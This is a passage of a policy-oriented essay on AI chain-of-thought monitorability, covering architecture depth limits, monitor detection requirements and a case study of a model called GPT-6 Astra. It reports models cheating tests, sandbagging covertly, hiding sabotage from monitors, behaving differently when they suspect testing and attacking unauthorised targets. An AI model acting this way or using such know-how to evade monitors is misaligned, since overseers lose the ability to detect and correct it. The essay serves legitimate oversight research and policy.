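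Later work supports the broader point. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that reasoning can become obscure without any training pressure on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a further study in which the effect of training on outputs carried over to new tasks. A ban on scoring the chain of thought would therefore leave a gap, and a ban on scoring outputs would end most useful training. A disclosure clause is more practical:

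> A developer must disclose to testers every training reward that depends on a model's reasoning text or that penalises the model for mentioning a behaviour in its answers. The developer must repeat the detection tests after such training.

Companies would object to revealing how they train their models. The repeated tests would also be expensive, although a developer could run a small set during training and the full set at the end. Schulz lists ways to reduce spillover, such as having one model reason and another write the answer, but these methods need more computation and few researchers have tested them.

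### Training for informative reasoning

Some training makes reasoning more useful to a monitor, and a rule shouldn't discourage it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its own output. This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

For each prompt, the researchers sample several pieces of reasoning, each with its output. They then calculate how likely the model would be to produce each output after each piece of reasoning:

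*reward = log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the sampled reasoning) ÷ length of output*

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is so bland that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative reasoning so that training concentrates on less informative reasoning. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving words private meanings.

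They tried this on model organisms that misbehaved and wrote misleading reasoning:

| Model | Misbehaviour, before and after | Share of remaining misbehaviour the monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding model that cheats on tests | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| A customer-service model that denies product defects | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

The coding monitor's false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changed meanings, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. In separate experiments on ordinary models, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict with a probe that read activations. The training could therefore help a developer whose monitor doesn't rely only on text.

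These are large improvements, but a monitor that catches 37.4% of cheating would still fall far short of a 95% requirement. The researchers used deliberately damaged models for the recovery experiments, and don't yet know whether the gains would carry over to natural failures in stronger agents or survive further training.

### Telling real improvement from cosmetic improvement

A regulator can't judge such training by whether it makes the reasoning easier to read. Under Emmons and colleagues' grading rules, reasoning can count as fully legible even if it reveals nothing about the model's final output. Text can also look important without affecting the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues restarted models 50 times from each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the same answer. In one case, a remark about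 checking for a mistake changed nothing, while a similar second remark raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying which steps mattered, especially when the answer was correct.

A regulator could use the same restarting method to check whether training had made reasoning more influential or just longer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues did this and found influential steps in somewhat more chains of thought after their training, but the differences could have been due to chance, and some chains roughly doubled in length. A monitor can use text that didn't influence the decision, such as "Let's hack", but that text may be less dependable because the model could stop writing it without performing any worse.

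Improved scores can mislead as well. *Learning to Be Monitored* shows that OpenAI's lenient scoring of hint tests gives only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that a monitor detects, and derives a lower limit to go with it:

*upper limit = t ÷ R, or 1 if that is less*

*lower limit = (t + R − 1) ÷ R, or 0 if that is more*

Here *t* is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and *R* is the smallest share that the hint could have caused. In the earlier example, *R* was 60 out of 85, or about 71%. A monitor that flagged that share would score 100% on the upper limit but only 35 out of 60, or about 58%, on the lower limit. In one of the study's tests, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points after training, while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. A regulator should want both scores to rise, or use tests in which the model almost never gives the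 hinted answer without the hint, because the two limits are then nearly equal.

A change in behaviour can also look like a change in monitorability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which a model keeps misbehaving but its reasoning now exposes the misbehaviour, from "replacement", in which it switches to different reasoning and behaves better. Both are welcome, but only revelation shows that a monitor would catch the misbehaviour that remains. Testers can tell them apart by reporting both how often the model misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor catches.

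The best check is to repeat the sabotage test after the training, using kinds of sabotage and monitors that the developer hasn't used. If detection improves only with the developer's own monitor, the model may have learned to suit that monitor. Testers should also run the full monitoring system with and without the chain of thought. Even if the chain of thought seems clear and candid, it is misleading the system if the system catches more sabotage without it.

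## Would a limit on architecture work better?

A detection test needs a model to test, but a regulator could apply a limit on architecture to a plan and so stop the most opaque designs before a developer has spent much on them. The limit couldn't replace the detection test, because an ordinary transformer can stay well within the limit while its written reasoning becomes useless to a monitor. A limit also depends on what counts as a readable step, and nobody has found a reliable way to decide this before training without referring to text or other material that people made.

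### Opaque serial depth

The obvious quantity to limit is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate result. Counting layers gives a rough figure, but developers could argue about whether, for example, a step that only rescales numbers counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids this argument by counting elementary operations.

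Opaque serial depth is measured on a graph of a model's whole run. Each node is a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and each arrow carries a result to an operation that uses it. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, the graph contains 1,000 copies of the network, and each copy takes in the tokens that earlier copies wrote. Someone then marks the nodes whose contents people can understand, such as the written tokens, as "interpretable bottlenecks". The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between one bottleneck and the next.

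Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the path. A computer can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then adding the results in two pairs, then adding the last two. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so adding twice as many numbers takes only one more round, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

There are usually many ways to compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest. It also restricts the size of the graph, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest version is generally impractical, so researchers use the depth of a version they have as an upper bound. This suits a regulator, who can require the developer to produce a valid version whose depth is under the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program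 that calculates a bound in seconds, while a person may need several hours. On four Gemma models, its bounds were 27% to 29% higher than those they calculated by hand.

Their analysis shows how much the design matters. Here *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* how many numbers the model keeps for each token:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
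| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent reasoning for *K* steps | *K* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between tasks | No limit in these terms |

The case for limiting depth rests partly on complexity theory. If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow computations can't solve large enough instances of certain problems, including a standard form of planning. This supports the idea that a long plan has to pass through the text. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow, so nobody can use it to work out whether a particular act of sabotage takes 2,000 steps or 20,000.

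### Redwood's version

Any figure for depth depends on which nodes someone marks as interpretable. At Redwood, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set three conditions for marking a node:

1. The model first learned to produce material that people understand at that node, by imitating text, code, images or audio.
2. Virtually all the tokens that the node can produce got their meanings from this early training. The exceptions are tokens with a meaning that somebody assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text.
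3. Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

They call such nodes "natural-language-rooted" and the resulting measure NLS depth. The second condition excludes models that pass along lists of numbers or use extra tokens with no human meaning. The third excludes latent-reasoning models that use an autoencoder to turn their activations into paragraphs after each step and back into activations before the next. Every step would pass through English words, but if the translation were nearly perfect, the model would be reasoning in activations just as before.

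For a standard transformer, the measure comes to roughly

*NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)*

The hidden size is *D* in the table above, the sequence length is the number of tokens the model processes at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each layer contains four large sums that depend on the hidden size and one that runs over all the tokens. The 17 covers the rest.

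Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a sequence length of 131,072. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

*60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160*

This figure holds for a whole run at that length, because the count restarts at each written token. Doubling the hidden size would raise the figure only to 5,400, and looping the layers twice would raise it to 10,320. If the model instead took 1,000 latent steps, feeding its final state back into the first layer each time, the depth would be 5.16 million.

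Even the doubling is large by historical standards. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that continued scaling of ordinary transformers would increase depth by about 22% a year, which would double it in three to four years. They found no open model with a written chain of thought and a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth.

A depth limit is better than a ban on loops or recurrence. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same layers restricts what it can compute. A ban on recurrence would also cover the Mamba architecture, which normally passes a hidden state from token to token. But the same result can be computed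 in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

The limit has to apply to the whole run, however, not only to the computation for each token. In one proposed looped design, early layers can use what later layers computed for previous tokens. These results don't pass through text, so the depth grows with every token even if the model loops only twice for each one.

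### What the measure misses

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that people could calculate before training, so they made it insensitive to most of what ordinary training does. The 60-layer model's depth would still be 5,160 if reinforcement learning turned its chain of thought into gibberish, if the developer rewarded bland reasoning, or if the developer trained the model to compress several written steps into a single pass.

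A shallow model can also learn from the output of a deep one. Without becoming any deeper, it might pick up skills it wouldn't have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train on the output of deep models.

Some depth is harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, adding about 100 steps each time. These roughly 12,200 steps make up most of the model's depth, although the operation uses nothing the model has learned and couldn't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They think a company could justify an exception by disclosing how little computation the operation uses, without revealing much about its design. The open model Kimi-K3 is a harder case. Its unusual attention mechanism increases its depth,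 which they find somewhat worrying, but probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

The measure also misses one change they consider dangerous. Suppose a company already uses models with very deep latent reasoning, and then lets them exchange activations instead of text. The depth may hardly change, because each model was already deep, but the whole group could now plan together unobserved. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation that doesn't pass through text. That total rises quickly as ordinary models grow, so it is useful mainly for detecting the sudden jump when many agents start to share internal states.

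Different methods of counting depth give very different results for the same model. The depth of Gemma 3 1B is at most 1,954 by Redwood's method, 4,490 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculation and 5,728 by their program. All three can be correct, because they are upper bounds and the two groups define an elementary operation differently. A legal limit would have to specify one method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both in the same way.

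These problems are serious for a tight limit and minor for a loose one. A limit of 20,000 would allow the 60-layer model to loop three times, but DeepSeek's harmless rescaling would use up 12,200 of it. A limit of 100,000 would leave ample room for such oddities and still exclude the model with 1,000 latent steps, which is more than 50 times as deep as that limit allows. But it would let the 60-layer model loop 19 times, and nobody has shown that such a model would still need to write out its plans.

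### Can anyone define a readable step without naming language?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a node is interpretable. The first is to test whether people can use the node's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Testers could use monitorability tests like OpenAI's, or search for questions that people can't answer even though the node is known to contain the information. In principle, the contents don't have to be language. They could be activations, if a tool could make them understandable to people, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only translations into text, for simplicity.

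With this method, a developer wouldn't know the depth of a new design until it had trained and tested a model, so the limit would lose its main advantage. A regulator who used the method would in effect be applying an outcome requirement.

The second way is to look at what training optimised the node to do. A node counts as interpretable if training directly pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and if other incentives were weak. A model that learned to predict what people write should use words in roughly the way people do. A regulator could use a training plan to check this, but would have to judge how weak the other incentives were. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning still shapes the chain of thought less than early training on text does, but that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

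Redwood's three conditions are a version of the second method that accepts any normal training instead of judging incentives, so gibberish still counts. The two groups still disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model receives a weighted blend of its likely next tokens instead of a single chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blends as interpretable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never encountered such blends while learning from human text. Over 1,000 of these steps, the 60-layer model would have a depth of 5,160 if the blends counted as readable and 5.16 million if they didn't.

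Sheffield and colleagues also consider two definitions that avoid language. One would define a bottleneck as any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, whereas a state of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each carries 131,072, more than 7,000 times as much. A bit limit would therefore rule out most latent reasoning. But it would accept a private code of invented tokens, since those carry just as few bits. A developer could also get around it by doing a large computation once, storing the result and releasing it a few bits at a time. A strict limit might also encourage a model to pack hidden information into each token, though Sheffield and colleagues aren't sure how convincing that argument is.

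The other language-free definition is based on how the model learns. In training, software usually calculates how a small change to each internal number would affect the result, then adjusts the model accordingly. This calculation, called backpropagation, stops at a chosen token, because a model can't write a word that is slightly more "dog" and slightly less "cat". The rule could count any point where backpropagation stops as a bottleneck. Sheffield and colleagues think this would be useful as part of a definition but not enough by itself. Future training might use different methods, and latent reasoning might work well even without such adjustments.

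The three definitions would treat common designs as follows:

| What the model passes between steps | Rooted in human material? | Few bits at a time? | No backpropagation through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text that training has garbled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented tokens with no human meaning | No | Yes | Depends on the training |
| Whole drafts, in a text-only diffusion model | Yes | No | Usually yes |
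| Continuous states, trained in the usual way | No | No | No |

None of the definitions excludes garbled text. Requiring the text to stay grammatical would exclude it, but would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean. Another option is to have a second model reword the reasoning and check that the first model performs just as well using the reworded version. This would expose a code hidden in the choice of words, but only after training. The check could also fail if a developer trained a translator to turn arbitrary data into sentences whose meaning survived rewording but was unrelated to what the model was working out.

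A rule can define a bottleneck without mentioning language, but so far it can't ensure in advance that people will be able to interpret what passes through. A narrow channel limits how much information gets through, but doesn't make that information understandable to people. Before training, the best available reason to expect people to understand it is that the model will learn by imitating things people made, such as prose, code or images. The alternative is to test whether people or tools can understand the contents, which can only be done once there is a model to test.

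### The argument over timing and coverage

One critic commenting on Hubinger's proposal preferred it to no commitment, but thought a ban on neuralese designs would work better while AI companies are competing so hard. By the time a model fails a sabotage test, the developer has paid to train it, and employees who worked hard on it want to release it. They can dispute the result, because people disagree about how much elicitation is fair and how well the test represents real use. They can also improve the monitor and claim that it is now good enough. Going back to an earlier design means paying for another training run, so the critic expected half-measures, such as a little extra training to repair monitorability, and then the same fight over the next model.

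This objection is largely right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor, although no rule required the company to hold it back. A law with fixed rates, independent testers and a set level of elicitation would leave less to argue about than the voluntary agreement Hubinger had in mind, but abandoning a finished model would be just as expensive.

A defender of the proposal replied that developers will find it easier to drop a neuralese design from the next training run once they have clear evidence that it harms monitorability. Without that evidence, opponents of the design have only theory. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might not improve a model's silent reasoning much at first and only make it improve faster from one generation to the next.

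Suppose that an old and a new design can both do ten-minute tasks without writing anything. With each generation, the length of the longest task they can do this way doubles for the old design and quadruples for the new one. The first models look equally safe. After one more generation the lengths are 20 and 40 minutes, and testers might attribute the difference to chance or better training. After three generations they are 80 minutes and more than ten hours, but by then the developer has organised its research around the new design.

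Nobody knows whether progress would follow this pattern. If it did, an outcome requirement would still block the later models, but only after changing course had become very hard. The case for acting early is strongest where the theory predicts an enormous change, as with 1,000 latent steps. It is much weaker for a design that only doubles the depth, and waiting for test results seems more reasonable there.

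The critic also pointed out that sabotage tests cover only a few kinds of behaviour that people already know to look for, whereas a chain of thought can reveal things nobody thought to test, such as the agents' motive in the Hugging Face attack. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety. But this objection supports an architecture limit less than it seems to, because the limit only makes a model depend on text for long reasoning, and developers can still train that text until it reveals nothing unexpected. The critic also raised the worry that neuralese makes scheming more likely, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for it.

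Another participant defended Hubinger's rule because it applies however a model becomes hard to monitor. Even if developers avoid putting pressure on the text, larger models that use fewer tokens will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is the best argument against relying on architecture alone. A wider or better-trained model can do more in each pass at almost the same depth, and Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing. A depth limit might therefore do nothing to prevent the most likely kind of decline in monitorability.

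A third participant distinguished two problems that people call neuralese. The first is that the text of ordinary transformers becomes unreadable, which the participant thought developers would definitely have to deal with. The second is architectures with unlimited serial depth, which the participant tentatively gave only a 25% chance of becoming a problem but considered potentially much more dangerous. The participant thought a ban on these architectures was feasible because they have a precise mathematical definition. The definition is precise about the length of a path, but not about which bottlenecks to choose. A depth limit still suits the problem of unlimited serial depth, but only a detection test addresses unreadable text.

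### Combining the two rules

The critic's own suggestion was to adopt both. An architecture limit would take some of the pressure off the tests, because fewer models would reach them with a design that was likely to fail. It would also give researchers more time to develop interpretability tools. A combined rule could read:

> A developer may not train a near-frontier model whose opaque serial depth over a whole run could exceed the regulator's limit, unless smaller models of the same design have met the required detection and false alarm rates. Every near-frontier model, whatever its depth, must meet those rates before it can act on the developer's own systems.

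With a limit of 100,000, the first sentence wouldn't affect the ordinary 60-layer model or a version that looped twice. Both would go on to the detection test, which the looped version could pass with a good activation monitor even if its text revealed little. The model with 1,000 latent steps couldn't be trained at full size until smaller versions had passed.

The words "could exceed" matter because a developer may be able to increase the number of loops after training. The regulator would have to check the highest number of loops the model can usefully run, not just the number in use during the inspection. The rule does not apply to small experimental models, since researchers need them to develop tools for reading latent reasoning.

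The exception is the hardest part to get right. Without it, the limit would rule out even a design that a tool could monitor well. The Frontier Model Forum, whose advice on architectures has a similar exception, says only that monitorability plausibly depends on a model's need for written reasoning. But if the exception is too generous, a developer could use a few small models to win approval for a design whose dangers appear only at a larger size. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring each generation of models to pass before the developer trains a larger one. That would slow the developer down, but it would also show whether silent reasoning was improving faster than it had under the old design.

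The critic was also interested in keeping the limit on architecture but replacing the pass mark with a duty to disclose results that an outside party had checked. Developers would have less reason to game a test that couldn't block their model, and testers could use methods that are too unreliable for a pass mark, such as audits of model organisms. But a developer whose ordinary transformer had become unmonitorable could publish that fact and deploy the model anyway, because the pass mark was the only part of the combined rule that could stop it. This version might still be a sensible first step while the tests are unreliable.

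## What would each kind of rule have said about GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed an outcome requirement that covered deliberate underperformance, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, might have failed too. A loose architecture limit would almost certainly have allowed Astra. A disclosure duty would also have allowed it, but would have made OpenAI reveal more about the model's design. None of these verdicts is certain, because OpenAI said very little about how it built Astra, although it released detailed test results with the model in September 2026.

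### What OpenAI has said about the design

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from an anonymous source quoted in *The Information* on 1 September, two days before the release. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to use recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also says that OpenAI looped only a portion of the model.

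Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. He also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

So the looping is a press report that OpenAI left standing, and the depth is a company statement that outsiders can't check.

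### How well monitors could read Astra

OpenAI was much more open about its tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares Astra with Sol on Guan and colleagues' tests and some newer ones. It also describes adversarial tests, in which it told the models to misbehave and hide it:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol in ordinary tests | Results when OpenAI told Astra to hide sabotage |
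|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning | Astra evaded the monitor much more often than Sol did |
| Actions only | More monitorable | The monitor did much better than one reading only the text |
| Both | Less monitorable at most lengths | Astra almost never evaded a monitor built for the test |

Most of the decline in ordinary tests came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, so making Astra think for longer might restore some of the loss, though this would take more computation. Longer chains didn't always help. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains gave reasons that looked independent of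 that opinion.

The improvement in the actions-only scores is partly misleading. In one exercise, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

Controllability rose sharply. When its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which contributed its own results to the card, measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two sets of scores differ so much that a rule citing a controllability score would have to name the test.

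AISI also estimated that Astra, without writing anything, can solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems with a 50% success rate, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

OpenAI did test that, and the results depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors that saw everything caught nearly all the sabotage. They were much worse at catching sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told the models to sandbag and avoid detection, a monitor reading the text caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors on one set of questions, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

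Astra could not hide long reasoning, however. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that were too hard to do without a chain of thought, and a monitor with full access detected this every time. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this inference goes too far, because a model may need to write things down to carry out a harmful plan without needing to write anything incriminating. Bürger and colleagues' medical tests support his view. The monitor in the mathematics test was also set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use.

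### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra being more capable. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better initial training lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. The system card adds that OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new architecture did not cause the change in controllability.

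That last statement covers only controllability, not how much Astra can reason without writing text. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that some architectural changes do improve this kind of reasoning. A design that let Astra do more of it could have shortened its chains of thought, and shorter chains account for most of the decline in the ordinary tests. OpenAI's statement therefore doesn't rule out that architecture contributed to the decline, though nothing published shows how much.

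Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains everything. The decline was larger than he would have expected from the trend in earlier models, and controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas it had fallen during theirs. He suggests other possible causes, including indirect or accidental pressure on the text, and training data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought.

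OpenAI found that it had accidentally put pressure on some earlier models' chains of thought by scoring them during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably hadn't done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. So OpenAI's confidence about Astra deserves some weight, but a company can put pressure on chains of thought without noticing.

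Mowshowitz also thinks everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong. OpenAI can reverse the decline if a particular training choice caused it, but if greater capability did, every stronger model will probably be harder to monitor.

Researchers at Redwood worried more about Astra's successors. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence and so make the chain of thought useless. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that scaling up the technique would eventually hide nearly all of a model's reasoning. Neither objection depends on recurrence having done much damage in Astra.

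An outcome requirement applies regardless of what caused the decline, because a monitor misses the same attempts either way. But an architecture limit can prevent only the part of the decline that comes from architecture.

### Does Astra misbehave less?

OpenAI says it was confident in releasing a less monitorable model because its tests showed that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. In one test, both models continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work in a simulation, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was outside the task. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

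OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the chain of thought, so a model whose chain of thought revealed less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The planted-target test doesn't have this problem, since testers could see from Astra's actions whether it had attacked.

But Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, which had three days to examine Astra, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way. A moderate drop in attacks on the planted target would have reassured Mowshowitz, but a drop to zero makes him suspect that Astra can detect when it would get caught.

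In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, however, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers, which the task did not authorise, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In the results that OpenAI included in the card, malicious behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI didn't know how much this affected its behaviour.

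Astra probably breaks rules less often than Sol in everyday coding, but the evidence for this is much weaker in situations where Astra expects not to be caught. None of this would matter under an outcome requirement like Hubinger's, because it doesn't depend on what a model would choose to do.

### The verdict under an outcome requirement

The third Heron clause would have required OpenAI's monitoring system to flag at least 95% of forbidden acts before they succeeded, while flagging at most 1% of honest runs. The test would have taken place before Astra could act on OpenAI's own systems, some time before the public release.

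If the list of forbidden acts included sandbagging, Astra would almost certainly have failed. OpenAI ran the first layer of its working monitor, which it designed to catch more than the later layers, on the sandbagging tests. That layer caught almost none of Astra's deliberate errors on the multiple-choice questions and fewer than half of those on coding tasks, even when OpenAI hadn't told Astra to hide them. It also caught almost none of Sol's errors on the multiple-choice questions, so the rule would have exposed a general weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. A regulator that applied the rule consistently would have had to block Sol too, or leave sandbagging off the list until someone found a way to detect it.

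If the list covered only active sabotage, nobody could say from the published results whether Astra would have passed. One monitor caught nearly everything, but OpenAI built it for the test with little concern for false alarms, so it might have flagged far more than 1% of honest runs. The system OpenAI actually uses gives each alert a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert. Whether those attempts count as caught depends on whether a lower-priority alert satisfies the word "flags" and whether anyone would have read it before the sabotage succeeded.

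The required level of elicitation could also change the result. The card's evasion tests used instructions, which correspond to the gentler levels in Redwood's scheme. Training Astra to evade the monitor could only have lowered the score.

A monitor that reads activations could raise the detection rate on sandbagging. OpenAI has since described a system that first uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use. In September, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is a good result in a real incident, but it is only one case. Under an outcome requirement,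 OpenAI would get credit for the probes if they raised the detection rate, and it would have to repeat the sandbagging tests to find out.

A rule that counted only the chain of thought would have been stricter. Astra would have failed almost any serious minimum, because OpenAI's text-only monitors missed most of the sandbagging on one set of questions and also did badly on some of the sabotage. A rule that prohibited any decline from the previous model would also have blocked Astra, whether it used the text-only score or the score with everything visible.

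OpenAI has made a promise that resembles this last kind of rule. It writes in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it didn't give the limit. Pachocki's essay goes further, calling for "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes hold back a model, which bears on the objection that developers won't abandon one they have paid to train. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. OpenAI's stated reason was that it needed more time to meet its safety standards in general, so the case doesn't show that a poor monitorability score alone would stop a release.

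### The verdict under an architecture limit

A regulator could have applied a depth limit to OpenAI's plans before OpenAI trained Astra. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra would have been well under the loose limit of 100,000 discussed earlier. A model with a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's could exceed that limit only if GPT-4's depth were above 50,000. By Redwood's formula, that would take nearly 600 layers with the hidden size and sequence length from the earlier example. Frontier models today probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

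A tighter limit would be harder to apply. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, but suppose it had 100 layers and a depth of 8,600. Astra's depth could then be anywhere from 4,300 to 17,200. Astra would pass a limit of 20,000, but whether it would pass a limit of 10,000 would depend on a figure OpenAI hasn't given. A ban on recurrence would have prohibited Astra regardless of its depth, if *The Information*'s report is correct.

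It is also unclear from Pachocki's wording whether he counted the depth of a whole run, from one written token to the next, or only the computation for a single token. A regulator would need the figure for the whole run. If he counted only a single token, and Astra has a looped design in which depth grows with every token, a long run could exceed even the loose limit. Nothing published suggests that Astra works this way, but a regulator would need to see the design to rule it out.

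The regulator would also need to know how many times Astra could usefully loop. A 100-layer model of this size would reach the limit of 100,000 after about 12 passes through the whole stack, so the limit would have stopped OpenAI well before the thousands of passes that worry people most. The best argument for having had such a limit in September is that it would have restricted what came next, at OpenAI and elsewhere, though it would have done little about Astra. Mynet relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the same technique, and Kahn quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's warning that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

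If OpenAI is right about the cause, though, Astra would have been about as monitorable under a limit that forced OpenAI to remove the loops as under a limit that Astra passed. The missing evidence is a comparison between Astra and a similar model trained in the same way but without recurrence. If the model without recurrence wrote longer and more revealing chains of thought, the case for a tight limit would be much stronger.

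### The verdict under a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty would have let OpenAI release Astra. The system card already covers much of what such a duty would require, including detailed results that embarrass the company. The duty would mainly have added information about the architecture. Under Davies and Bearman's proposal, qualified outsiders would have seen enough of the design to determine whether Astra loops and what Pachocki's factor of two means. Under Redwood's proposal, they would have learned this while OpenAI was still developing the design, instead of from a leak two days before release.

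Outside evaluators would also have needed better access. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for only two of its three days and couldn't see Sol's at all, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with an older model's. In AISI's long hacking exercises, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

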